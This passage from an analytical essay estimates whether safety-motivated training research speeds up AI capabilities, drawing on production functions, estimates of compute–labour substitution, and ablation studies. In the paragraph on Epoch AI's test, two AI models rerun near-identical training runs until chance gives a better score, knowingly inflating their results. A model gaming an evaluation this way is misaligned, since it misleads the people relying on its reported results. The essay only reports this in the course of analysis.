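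The formula leaves out such differences because it treats researchers as interchangeable, and it gives a much smaller effect than Christiano's estimate for their own work. Christiano guessed that their work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put them among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, though not among the top ten, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. This matches the few tenths of a per cent mentioned earlier, since 0.3 per cent of three or four years is about four days. With λ at 0.31 and a field of 5,000 people, the formula implies that one more capabilities researcher would speed up progress by only 0.006 per cent, about a fiftieth of Christiano's figure. The field was smaller in those years, but even with 1,000 people the formula gives only about a tenth of that figure.

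Some of that work was not a side effect of safety research. Christiano included early language model training, and argued elsewhere that people who cared about safety had sped up AI almost entirely by advancing it on purpose, especially through OpenAI's work on GPT-3, an early large language model. His guess is therefore not an estimate of B, but it does suggest how unevenly contributions are spread. If λ is 0.31, the marginal effects of all the researchers in a field add up to about 31 per cent of its speed. Had Christiano ranked fiftieth with an effect of 0.3 per cent, the top fifty people would account for at least 15 of those 31 percentage points. A group of 20 typical safety researchers would still add about an hour a year, but if one of them had an effect as large as Christiano's, the group would add more than a day.

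## Whether ideas or computing power limit progress

Christiano's exponent of 0.31 covers both crowding and the sharing of computing power. The argument that ideas limit progress is a reason to separate the two. If the labs already have more ideas than they can test, another from a safety group has to wait its turn. But if their chips are running dull experiments because nobody has thought of better ones, the same idea could speed up progress far more than the group's share of the headcount suggests.

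### How research turns ideas and compute into algorithms

Suppose a researcher thinks of a change to the training method. Someone codes it and trains two small models, one with the change and one without. If the change helps, the team repeats the comparison on larger models, because many changes that help small models do nothing for large ones. Changes that still help go into the next big training run. The thinking and coding take labour, and the comparisons take compute.

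Economists describe such a process with a production function, a formula that gives the output from the amount of each input. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one:

improvement in algorithms per year = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality that the algorithms have already reached, φ (phi) determines whether further improvements get easier or harder to find as A rises, and θ (theta) is a constant. F is the effective research effort. The exponent λ measures crowding, as before, but it no longer covers the sharing of compute, which is now inside F:

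F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

K is the compute available for experiments, L is labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so researchers who are short of compute can largely make up for it by choosing their experiments better. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and at 0 they are strict complements, so extra ideas are useless without extra compute to test them. At 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

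For a numerical example, let good ideas stand for the labour input, give both inputs a starting value of 1 and equal weight, and hold compute fixed. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and doubling the ideas gives F = 1 ÷ (½ + ¼), or 1.33. The same calculation for other values gives:

| σ | Relation between ideas and compute | Effort with 2× the ideas | With 1,000× | With unlimited ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
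| 2.58 | close substitutes | 1.47 | 330 | no ceiling |
| 1 | borderline | 1.41 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | mild complements | 1.40 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | strong complements | 1.33 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | strict complements | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unless labour and computing power are strict complements, doubling research labour raises research effort by between a third and a half, and the value of σ matters little until the increase is much larger, such as a thousandfold, when it matters enormously. Most people who study σ want to know what would happen if millions of AI systems started doing AI research, so they care about the right-hand side of the table. A safety group of twenty adds a fraction of a per cent to the world's research labour, and the gain from so small an addition depends on how much weight labour currently has.

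Spending gives a rough idea of that weight. A lab that spends sensibly will shift money between staff and compute until an extra dollar buys the same amount of research either way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that in this case 1 per cent more of an input raises research effort by 1 per cent times that input's share of the budget. It cites an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. If labour's share is a third, 10 per cent more researchers would multiply effort by 1.1^(1/3), an increase of 3.2 per cent. This is close to Christiano's guess of 3 per cent, but it doesn't account for crowding, and labour's share may have fallen since then as the labs' compute bills grew.

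The bottom row of the table shows no return to extra ideas when ideas and compute are strict complements, but this holds only if ideas are not the scarce input. If a lab has enough compute to test twice as many good ideas as it currently has, doubling its ideas doubles its research effort. Knowing σ is therefore not enough to tell whether ideas or compute limit progress.

### Estimates from the labs' spending

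Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the way OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. In this framework, σ is the percentage rise in compute per researcher for each 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years. A lab that minimises its costs should respond by buying far more compute per researcher if the two are close substitutes, and by keeping the ratio the same if they are strict complements.

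The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from a business database, wages from company accounts or from job advertisements and salary websites, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they took estimates of each company's training compute and assumed that research always used a third as much, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024.

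When they measured compute in raw FLOP, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour close substitutes. When they instead measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, meaning experiments about as large as a leading model's training run, the estimate was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for strict complements.

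The two results conflict because the largest training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. If a unit of compute costs a tenth of what it did, but the largest run uses a hundred times as many units, an experiment on that scale costs ten times as much as before. So when compute is measured in FLOP, the labs bought much more of it as its price fell, but when it is measured in near-frontier experiments, they kept buying it even as its price rose.

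Neither estimate is reliable. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the raw-compute figure fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1, the threshold for complements. The near-frontier figure stayed close to zero or below it in every check, but this is partly because they assume that research always uses a third as much compute as training. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run never changes, so the estimate reflects only changes in its headcount. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments. Experiments would then have used nine times as much compute as final training runs, not a third as much. An error in the assumed ratio would change σ if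 its proportion varied over the years, but not if it stayed constant.

Whitfill and Wu both co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings "inconclusive". Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs give teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to vary the amount of AI labour, or to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill also argue for experiments in a post for Epoch AI, saying that the existing debate rests on shaky data and assumptions.

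Without a reliable estimate, other writers pick a value or avoid the question. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a ρ of −0.2, which corresponds to a σ of 0.83. With that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast, close to the ceiling of 32 in the table. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiment compute out of its model but acknowledges that such compute could be a strong complement to labour.

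The history of deep learning also seems a good reason to doubt that raw compute and labour are strict complements. Compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude since the field's early days. If the two were strong complements, one should have become a hard limit by now, slowing progress to the pace of the scarcer input. The argument has less force for near-frontier experiments, because the number a lab can afford may have changed much less.

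### What small experiments can reveal

Whitfill and Wu's formula for near-frontier experiments has one more term, and it matters more for training science than the elasticity does:

near-frontier experiments = x × (research compute ÷ compute for a frontier training run)

Here x is the benefit of working on small models. If researchers can accurately predict what will happen at full scale from experiments a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. A lab whose research compute is a third of a frontier run could then do the equivalent of 333 near-frontier experiments. If a new finding let the lab rely on experiments ten times smaller, that number would rise to 3,333 with the same chips.

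Training science often aims to make this kind of prediction. Its findings may therefore be most valuable to a lab when compute is the bottleneck, because they help the lab get more from the compute it has. The argument that one more idea only adds to those waiting to be tested applies to a new optimizer, but not to a method that reduces the compute every test needs. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, which is reasonable for estimating σ but leaves out the way a small group might have a large effect.

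How high x can go is unclear. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson identifies this as a crux in the debate about an intelligence explosion, asking whether the important algorithmic improvements carry over from small models to large ones. METR (2026) warns that a model with 124 million parameters, trained on eight chips, probably differs greatly from one with more than 100 billion. But METR also notes that developers have used the Muon optimizer, which came from this kind of small-scale work, to train frontier-scale models such as GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. Many other published ideas worked on small models but gave no benefit, or did harm, in large ones.

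### Whether ideas are scarce

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, is the best-known recent advocate of the view that progress needs new ideas. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expected another age of research from 2026, give or take a few years. He predicted that scaling models up by another factor of 100 would make a difference but would not transform what they can do. If so, a lab cannot get the next large advance just by buying more compute. Sutskever has a commercial reason to hope this is true, since Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion, a small fraction of what OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026 alone.

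Labs with less compute seem to look harder for ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of DeepSeek, which developed a more efficient form of attention (the component that lets a language model relate one word to others) and a new method of reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and whatever led to success is strengthened). Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of compute pushes companies to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, while frontier labs may stick to proven methods because their failed runs cost much more. If so, the richest labs may leave good ideas untried, and a small group could find one of them. But Epoch AI adds that richer labs are better able to check whether an idea works at scale.

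People close to the work often say that computing power limits progress more than ideas do. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked AI researchers how much faster the field would move if advanced AI were helping with their research. Most named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint. In an online discussion of the same question, a commenter who had talked to people at the labs reported that most researchers can easily find useful ways to use all the compute they can get. On this account, a new researcher costs a lab more in experiments than in salary, which would explain why labs hire selectively and concentrate their compute on a few teams.

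Christiano went further and argued that the field overvalues ideas. Another safety researcher had suggested that some of the most valuable ideas come from people concerned with safety, who want designs more interesting than "stack more layers". Christiano agreed that they have such ideas but thought most were irrelevant to progress, and that capabilities researchers have plenty of them too. In Christiano's view, one of the field's most persistent inefficiencies was "how consistently it overweights clever ideas" compared with spending the money to train larger models. Christiano said this in the months after ChatGPT came out. The labs have since spent tens of billions of dollars on compute, so they have presumably corrected much of that inefficiency, and a good idea may be worth relatively more now.

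Whether ideas or computing power limit progress can depend on the scale of the experiments, as a small example from March 2026 shows. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes how Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, set an AI agent to improve the training of a small language model. Each test took about five minutes on one chip. In two days the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by about 11 per cent. The agent had plenty of changes to try, and testing them cost little because the model was tiny. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, 700 such tests cost less than $120. If each test instead needed 1,000 chips for a day, they would cost about $34 million.

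"Idea" means different things in these arguments. Most of the agent's 700 changes were adjustments that a competent engineer might have thought of, and the labs surely have more of those than they can test at scale. Sutskever means something on the level of a new way to train models, and a long list of possible adjustments isn't evidence that the labs have any ideas of that kind.

### Epoch AI's test of AI researchers

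In October 2026 Epoch AI published a test of whether AI systems could come up with a new training method themselves (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each (a GPU-hour is one hour of one chip's time) to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and cut them off from the internet. It asked them to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Post-training is the training a language model receives after pretraining.

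The standard of comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human invention that neither model had seen. A team that included researchers at MIT and Stanford introduced it in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In the usual form of reinforcement learning on code or mathematics, the model receives a single score for each attempt, which does not show where the attempt went wrong. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as the error message from a failed program, to give the model much more detailed guidance, and it needs no separate teacher model.

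GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gain when the methods were compared after similar amounts of time. A generous assessment would give it 35 per cent, but its method slowed training. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, according to the full report by Owen (2026), and Owen and Bye describe its technique as a failure. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results.

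Neither of the two leading models found a useful new training method, though each had thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. This is some evidence that such methods are scarce, and that in 2026 a lab could not yet replace a published finding by having an AI agent spend a few days looking for it. University researchers co-wrote SDPO, which also supports the view that ideas limit progress.

The test is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI compared the models with one human success and did not give human teams the same task and budget. For every published method that works, researchers have tried many that failed, and METR makes the same point about survivorship in small-scale research. A good human team told to invent something with 3,000 GPU-hours might also have failed. Each model also had a fixed amount of compute, so the results don't show whether ten times as much would have helped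 more than a better idea.

Owen and Bye also report results that count against ideas being the limit. Before they finished, newer models came out that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original. Because models that already had the idea still struggled to make it work, Epoch AI's test cannot distinguish a lack of ideas from a lack of skill in implementing them.

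Another experiment suggests that skill matters even more. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect gave 18 models a narrower task, again without the internet. They had to reduce the number of steps needed to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed level of error. The starting point was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 82 per cent of the gap, while GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36 per cent. No model invented a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect found that nearly all of them came up with the same successful ideas and differed mainly in how they ran their experiments. The better ones repeated tests with borderline results, retried ideas that had failed under an earlier setup, and removed changes that had stopped helping.

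Fable 5 did very well on this task but failed on Epoch AI's, most likely because the narrower task gave quick feedback and rewarded new combinations of known methods. On open-ended projects, agents seem to give up on ambitious goals too early. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two agents that dropped their most ambitious research targets within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. AI agents therefore already produce plenty of competent small improvements but few large ones so far, which makes a small improvement found by a safety group less valuable.

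### Murfet's conditional answer

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician then at the University of Melbourne, considered both possibilities in his answer for one branch of training science. He works on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory developed by Sumio Watanabe that underlies the earlier Bayesian result about simple and complex solutions. Classical statistics assumes that any change to a model's parameters changes its behaviour, but many changes to a neural network's parameters do not. Singular learning theory measures how much the parameters can vary around each solution without changing the network's behaviour.

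In simple cases the measure, called the local learning coefficient, is half the number of directions in which a small change makes the error worse. For a network with ten parameters, it is 5 if the error depends on all ten and 4 if two of them can vary freely. Simpler solutions have lower coefficients, and the theory predicts that an ideal Bayesian learner will move in jumps from these to more complex, accurate ones as it sees more data. Murfet and colleagues looked for something similar in the ordinary training of language models with about three million parameters, and found four or five stages that were mostly invisible in the error curve.

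In the 2024 interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Daniel Filan asked Murfet about the effect on capabilities. Murfet said that if AI can keep getting more capable without a deeper theory, the risk from developing one is low, because the labs do not need it. If progress stalls for lack of a theory, the risk is larger. In terms of the production function, a lab in that position would have plenty of compute but too few ideas for using it well, so an insight into learning could be very valuable.

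So far, 2026 looks like the first case. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the length of software task that AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. The labs are making this progress without an explanation of why training works. Sutskever may still be right that further scaling will not be enough, but progress has not visibly slowed at the start of the new age of research. The theory is also some way from being useful to a lab. Murfet said in the interview that it was still unclear whether its predictions about stages matter for very large models.

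Theory may be contributing to rapid progress in ways outsiders can't see, since the labs keep many of their methods secret. What limits progress could also change. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute, and that shortages of power or capital may slow that growth. A lab that could no longer train ever larger models would have more reason to search the literature for ways to use its chips better, and it would find papers that safety groups published years earlier, when the risk of publishing them looked low.

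## How much single ideas have contributed, and what they cost to find

Hobbhahn and Chan expected a few findings to matter far more than all the rest, and measurements of past progress in language models mostly support this. The typical improvement that developers adopted between 2017 and 2023 saves little compute. One idea, the Transformer, accounts for most of the total saving, and almost any research group could have paid for its published experiments.

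### Testing improvements one at a time

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They inferred this statistically from hundreds of published models, so their estimate does not show which inventions produced the saving. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments to try to account for the saving.

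The researchers began with ablations, which involve removing or replacing one part of a system and measuring the difference. They varied one component of a small Transformer at a time, including the optimizer (the rule that turns measured errors into parameter changes), the method of encoding word order, and the normalization steps that keep the model's internal numbers in a workable range. For each version, they measured the compute needed to reach the same error. Most changes gave a compute-equivalent gain of less than 2, and the choice between common schedules for the size of the training steps made almost no difference.

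The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing an older design with the Transformer, gives 21.7, but the measured combined gain was 7.9. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that, in the first version of the results, the changes researchers made to the Transformer after 2017 should together have given a gain of 3.5 but gave only 1.3.

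This matters for judging a small group's finding, because a group usually measures its improvement alone. In that example, the actual gain was only about a fifth of the predicted gain on a log scale (log 1.3 ÷ log 3.5 = 0.21). At that rate, a component that gives a 1.5-fold gain by itself would add a factor of 1.5^0.21, or about 1.09, to a method that already had the others. If methods improve threefold a year, as in the earlier illustration, that is about four weeks of progress at most. The tested components were also successes that developers kept, and most published ideas are never adopted. So the typical finding adds little, which is what defenders of small safety groups assume.

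### Where most of the gain came from

The older design was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one word at a time and carries a summary forward. A Transformer processes all the words of a passage at once during training. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted a scaling law to each:

error above the floor = a × C^(−α)

The floor is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. C is the training compute, a is a constant, and α (alpha) determines how fast the error falls as compute grows. The reported α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer.

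The effect of this small difference grows with compute. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067), or C^1.39. Each time the Transformer's compute grows tenfold, the LSTM's has to grow about 24-fold, so the Transformer's advantage grows by a factor of 2.4. The gain was 7.9 at a fairly high error and 29 at a lower error, which takes more compute to reach. At the compute levels of 2017, the fitted curves imply a gain of about 77.

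The other large contribution came from a change in how developers divide their compute. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a bigger model on less text or a smaller model on more. A rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 favoured bigger models. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla paper found that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated, rather than measured, the gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule. They assumed that the Chinchilla formula is correct and that developers had followed the older rule, though for many models outsiders don't know which rule the developers used.

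For a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as the frontier in 2023, they reconstructed a total gain of about 3,360. Because gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is to take logarithms, which add:

| Change | Gain | Log₁₀ of gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
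| Total | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The move to Transformers and the rebalancing together make up 88 per cent. The gains from both depend on scale, while the remaining changes gave roughly the same gain at every size tested.

The figure of 352 is an extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues ran the final experiments in three days on eight chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which discusses the paper's first version, objects that it extends the curves over five orders of magnitude of compute. The advantage grows 2.4-fold with each order of magnitude, and so about 87-fold over five, which means a small mistake in the slopes has a large effect. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the slopes 25 per cent smaller or larger, while keeping the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total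 ranged from 485 to 35,860. Few people have studied how to train large LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the gap.

The ranking is more reliable than the total, because the same two changes provided most of the gain in every variation they tried. Their total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000. They think the gap could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into units, many small improvements they did not test, or error in the slopes.

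### What the experiments cost

A small group has little chance of producing a large gain if finding one takes large experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. A researcher with only the compute used to train GPT-2 could have developed about half of the 36, and so could a researcher with only eight H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia.

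Nine of the innovations took almost no compute to develop. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so their inventors did not have to train a model to check that it still learned. Developing them could still require many chips at once, and one method of spreading training across machines used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. Eight H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would finish them in three and a half hours. At $2 an hour per chip, that would cost about $56.

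Setting Barnett's compute figures beside the gains that Gundlach and colleagues estimated shows how little the price of an experiment says about the value of the idea:

| Innovation | Compute in the original paper (FLOP) | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, an optimizer | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | under 2 |
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 352 |
| Rotary embedding, for word order | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | under 2 |
| RMSNorm, for normalization | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | under 2 |
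| SwiGLU, a change inside each layer | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | under 2 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 1.05 × 10²³ | 3.7 |

Each gain below 2 is for a whole type of component, such as the optimizer. The other two gains are for a compute budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The SwiGLU experiments used 14 times as much compute as the Transformer experiments. The Chinchilla experiments used about 2,600 times as much, because the old and new rules give similar results until models become large.

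These figures support the reply that ideas matter more than resources. Safety groups that do training science may have less than a thousandth of OpenAI's research compute, but one of them could still have run the Transformer experiments. Their share of the field's people, perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, is a better guide to their chance of having such an idea than their share of its compute. Small teams outside the companies have also produced widely used methods. Barnett attributes 7 of the 36 innovations, including AdamW, RMSNorm and FlashAttention (a faster way of computing attention), to universities, but did not record whether any of the inventors worked on safety.

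The ideas cost more to find than Barnett's figures show, however, because Barnett could count only published experiments. That leaves out failed attempts, the earlier research each idea built on, and later work to check that it held up in large models. If one in ten thousand cheap attempts led to something like the Transformer, the compute per success would still cost only about $560,000, but researchers would have to spend time on all ten thousand. Barnett's list also omits the methods that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret, which might have needed much larger experiments.

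Cheap discoveries may also be getting rarer. Among innovations that took more than a tiny amount of compute, the compute used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. Computing became only about 1.3 times cheaper each year, so the cost per innovation in dollars nearly doubled annually. If the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation of this kind would take 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $1.4 million at the price and speed assumed above. That is more than a quarter of the $5 million that all safety groups in training science were earlier assumed to spend on computing in a year. But researchers may be using more compute because they have more, and Barnett expects they would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner if they had less.

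### Why large labs gain most

A University of Chicago group that studies existential risk had drawn a similar distinction before Gundlach and colleagues published. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) call an innovation compute-dependent if it helps mainly at high levels of compute, and compute-independent if its gain is similar at every level. From published results on machine translation, they estimated the Transformer's gain at between 20 and 50. In English-to-German translation, for example, a basic Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP beat an earlier system trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

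Sanderson and colleagues then trained small language models of two sizes. The compute-independent changes gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent changes made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones. A researcher who had tested only the smaller size would probably have abandoned those changes.

They also class mixture-of-experts models as compute-dependent. These models contain many sub-networks but send each piece of text through only a few of them, which reduces the computation needed to run a very large model. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 7, whereas Gundlach and colleagues used a fixed gain of 2 from the literature. Forethought cites two further papers in which the gain grows with compute, one reporting 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other 20 at 10²⁰. Replacing the fixed gain of 2 with 7 raises the scale-dependent share of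 the reconstructed total from 88 to 97 per cent.

A small group can therefore badly underestimate its own finding. Suppose it measures a gain of 1.25 at 10¹⁷ FLOP and publishes it as a minor result. If the gain grew with compute as fast as the Transformer's advantage did, it would exceed 100 at 10²² FLOP. Such growth would be very unusual, since the changes made to the Transformer after 2017 hardly altered its slope, but a measurement at one size can't rule it out. The group could get some warning by training at several sizes and comparing the slopes, although the slopes of small models are uncertain.

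Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show how better algorithms can depend on compute:

capabilities = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. The term min(A, T) is the smaller of the two, so better algorithms help only until A reaches T. Suppose A is 50. A small developer with a T of 10 has capabilities of 10 × 10 = 100, and a large lab with a T of 200 has 50 × 200 = 10,000. If someone publishes an idea that doubles A to 100, the small developer still has 100 and the large lab has 20,000. The small developer gains nothing from the idea until it can buy more compute, even if it came up with the idea itself.

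Real innovations are less extreme, but rebalancing model size and data comes fairly close. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a gain of about 1.2-fold for a training budget of 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²², and about 46-fold at 10²⁵. They also estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have given a gain of about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give from better hardware over the same period. At the 2023 frontier, the gain from algorithmic progress was in the thousands.

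The speed-up from an idea thus depends on the compute of whoever uses it, and the inventor's budget does not limit it. This weakens any argument that a group's effect must be small because its budget is small. It also means that the Transformer's inventors deserve only part of the credit for a factor of 352, because the idea gave a far smaller gain until other people paid for larger training runs.

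Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the bias towards large models. Labs may have found methods that work best at scale because they were scaling up and looking for such methods. Researchers who expected their compute to stay limited might instead have found methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. If so, a small safety group's typical finding may be less useful to frontier labs than an idea developed inside one.

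Forethought adds that growing compute makes scale-dependent ideas easier to discover. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would outperform an LSTM so clearly that someone would soon notice. A small group that finds such an idea early may therefore give the labs a large gain, but one they would have made anyway as their training runs grew.

### Whether small developers catch up

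Developers with small budgets also benefit as hardware and published methods improve. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whether such a developer eventually catches up with one whose spending keeps growing exponentially depends on how one measures performance.

Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose it grows fourfold a year for the developer with a fixed budget and 16-fold for the lab. If performance is a test score, both approach the maximum of 100 per cent and the gap closes. If performance rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the gap widens every year. The boundary between these cases is performance that rises with the logarithm of the logarithm of effective compute. The gap then settles at log 2, because the logarithm of the lab's effective compute ends up twice as large as the other developer's.

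Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants it to be correct each time, so the agent's success rate can't rise above 100 per cent. The other wants the agent to complete longer and longer tasks, and task length has no obvious upper limit. The first engineer will eventually see little difference between a cheap model and a frontier one, but the second will continue to see one.

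Their model assumes that better algorithms help both developers equally. If the gains are larger at larger scale, the lab's effective compute grows faster, and its lead widens faster on measures with no upper limit. A published idea can therefore help many small developers reach the fixed threshold for a dangerous ability while extending the frontier labs' lead on open-ended work.

### Data and post-training

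Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in training data, and they measured error on text from a single dataset. Newer experiments suggest that this omits a large part of the progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one published training method and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models using different combinations of these methods and datasets, then scored them on ten fairly easy tests. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a gain of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 method to the 2025 one gave 3.7. On a log scale, data contributed about two thirds of the combined gain.

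Here too, the combined gain was smaller than the separate ones suggest. The separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold multiply to 44-fold, but Patel and Han measured a combined improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. All their methods were versions of the Transformer, so the comparison leaves out the gain from the Transformer itself and is compatible with the finding that the Transformer mattered most between 2012 and 2023.

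Better data may matter less at the frontier. The 2019 dataset consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. For the 2025 one, a trained classifier picked the most useful text from a far larger crawl of the web. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, but large ones may do better with more text, even if its average quality is lower. Forethought cites a paper which found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter the data at all. Patel and Han also point out that many changes to the models made large training runs possible by preventing them from breaking down, a benefit that compute savings in small runs do not reflect.

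Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. Millidge saw 2022 to 2024 largely as a period of scaling up, with real changes to algorithms starting to contribute more by mid-2025. Epoch AI thinks that data and scale dependence both matter, but that neither fully explains the pace of progress. It thinks data better explains why models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute.

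The evidence on post-training is much thinner, though the estimated gains are large. Epoch AI lists estimated gains of 5 to 30 for individual post-training innovations, and about 10 for early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A single idea may therefore contribute more in post-training than most of the components in the ablations did in pretraining. But these estimates cover well-known successes and depend on which tests the researchers chose. Barnett left post-training out, noting that its experiments may have cost less.

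Reinforcement learning in post-training probably depends on scale as well, because a model needs some successes to learn from. A model that succeeds on one attempt in a thousand and makes eight attempts at a problem has less than a 1 per cent chance of solving it at least once, compared with 57 per cent for a model that succeeds on one attempt in ten. Forethought considers strong scale dependence likely for this reason, and because small models stop improving much sooner under reinforcement learning, but says that nobody has conclusive evidence.

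The results on data are the most relevant to training science, because a method for tracing unwanted behaviour to particular training examples could also help a lab choose better data. Nobody has measured how much such a method would save a frontier lab. The gains Patel and Han measured came mainly from collecting and filtering web text, which the labs already do on a large scale.

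## How fast a published idea spreads, and how soon others would have found it

A published idea speeds up capabilities only if developers use it earlier than they otherwise would have. The gain in time is the difference between two dates:

counterfactual speed-up = date others would have had the idea in use − date they did

The speed-up from a published idea is the time between when developers start using it and when they would have used it anyway. It is therefore largest when developers adopt the idea quickly and others would have taken a long time to find it.

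Suppose a safety group publishes a training method on 1 March 2025. A lab tests it for six months and starts using it on 1 September. Without the paper, the lab's own staff would have thought of the method in January 2026, tested it for three months and used it from 1 April. The speed-up is seven months. Changing either date changes the result:

| Case | Lab uses the published method | Lab would have used its own version | Speed-up |
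|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 1 September 2025 | 1 April 2026 | 7 months |
| Slower adoption | 1 January 2026 | 1 April 2026 | 3 months |
| Faster rediscovery | 1 September 2025 | 1 November 2025 | 2 months |

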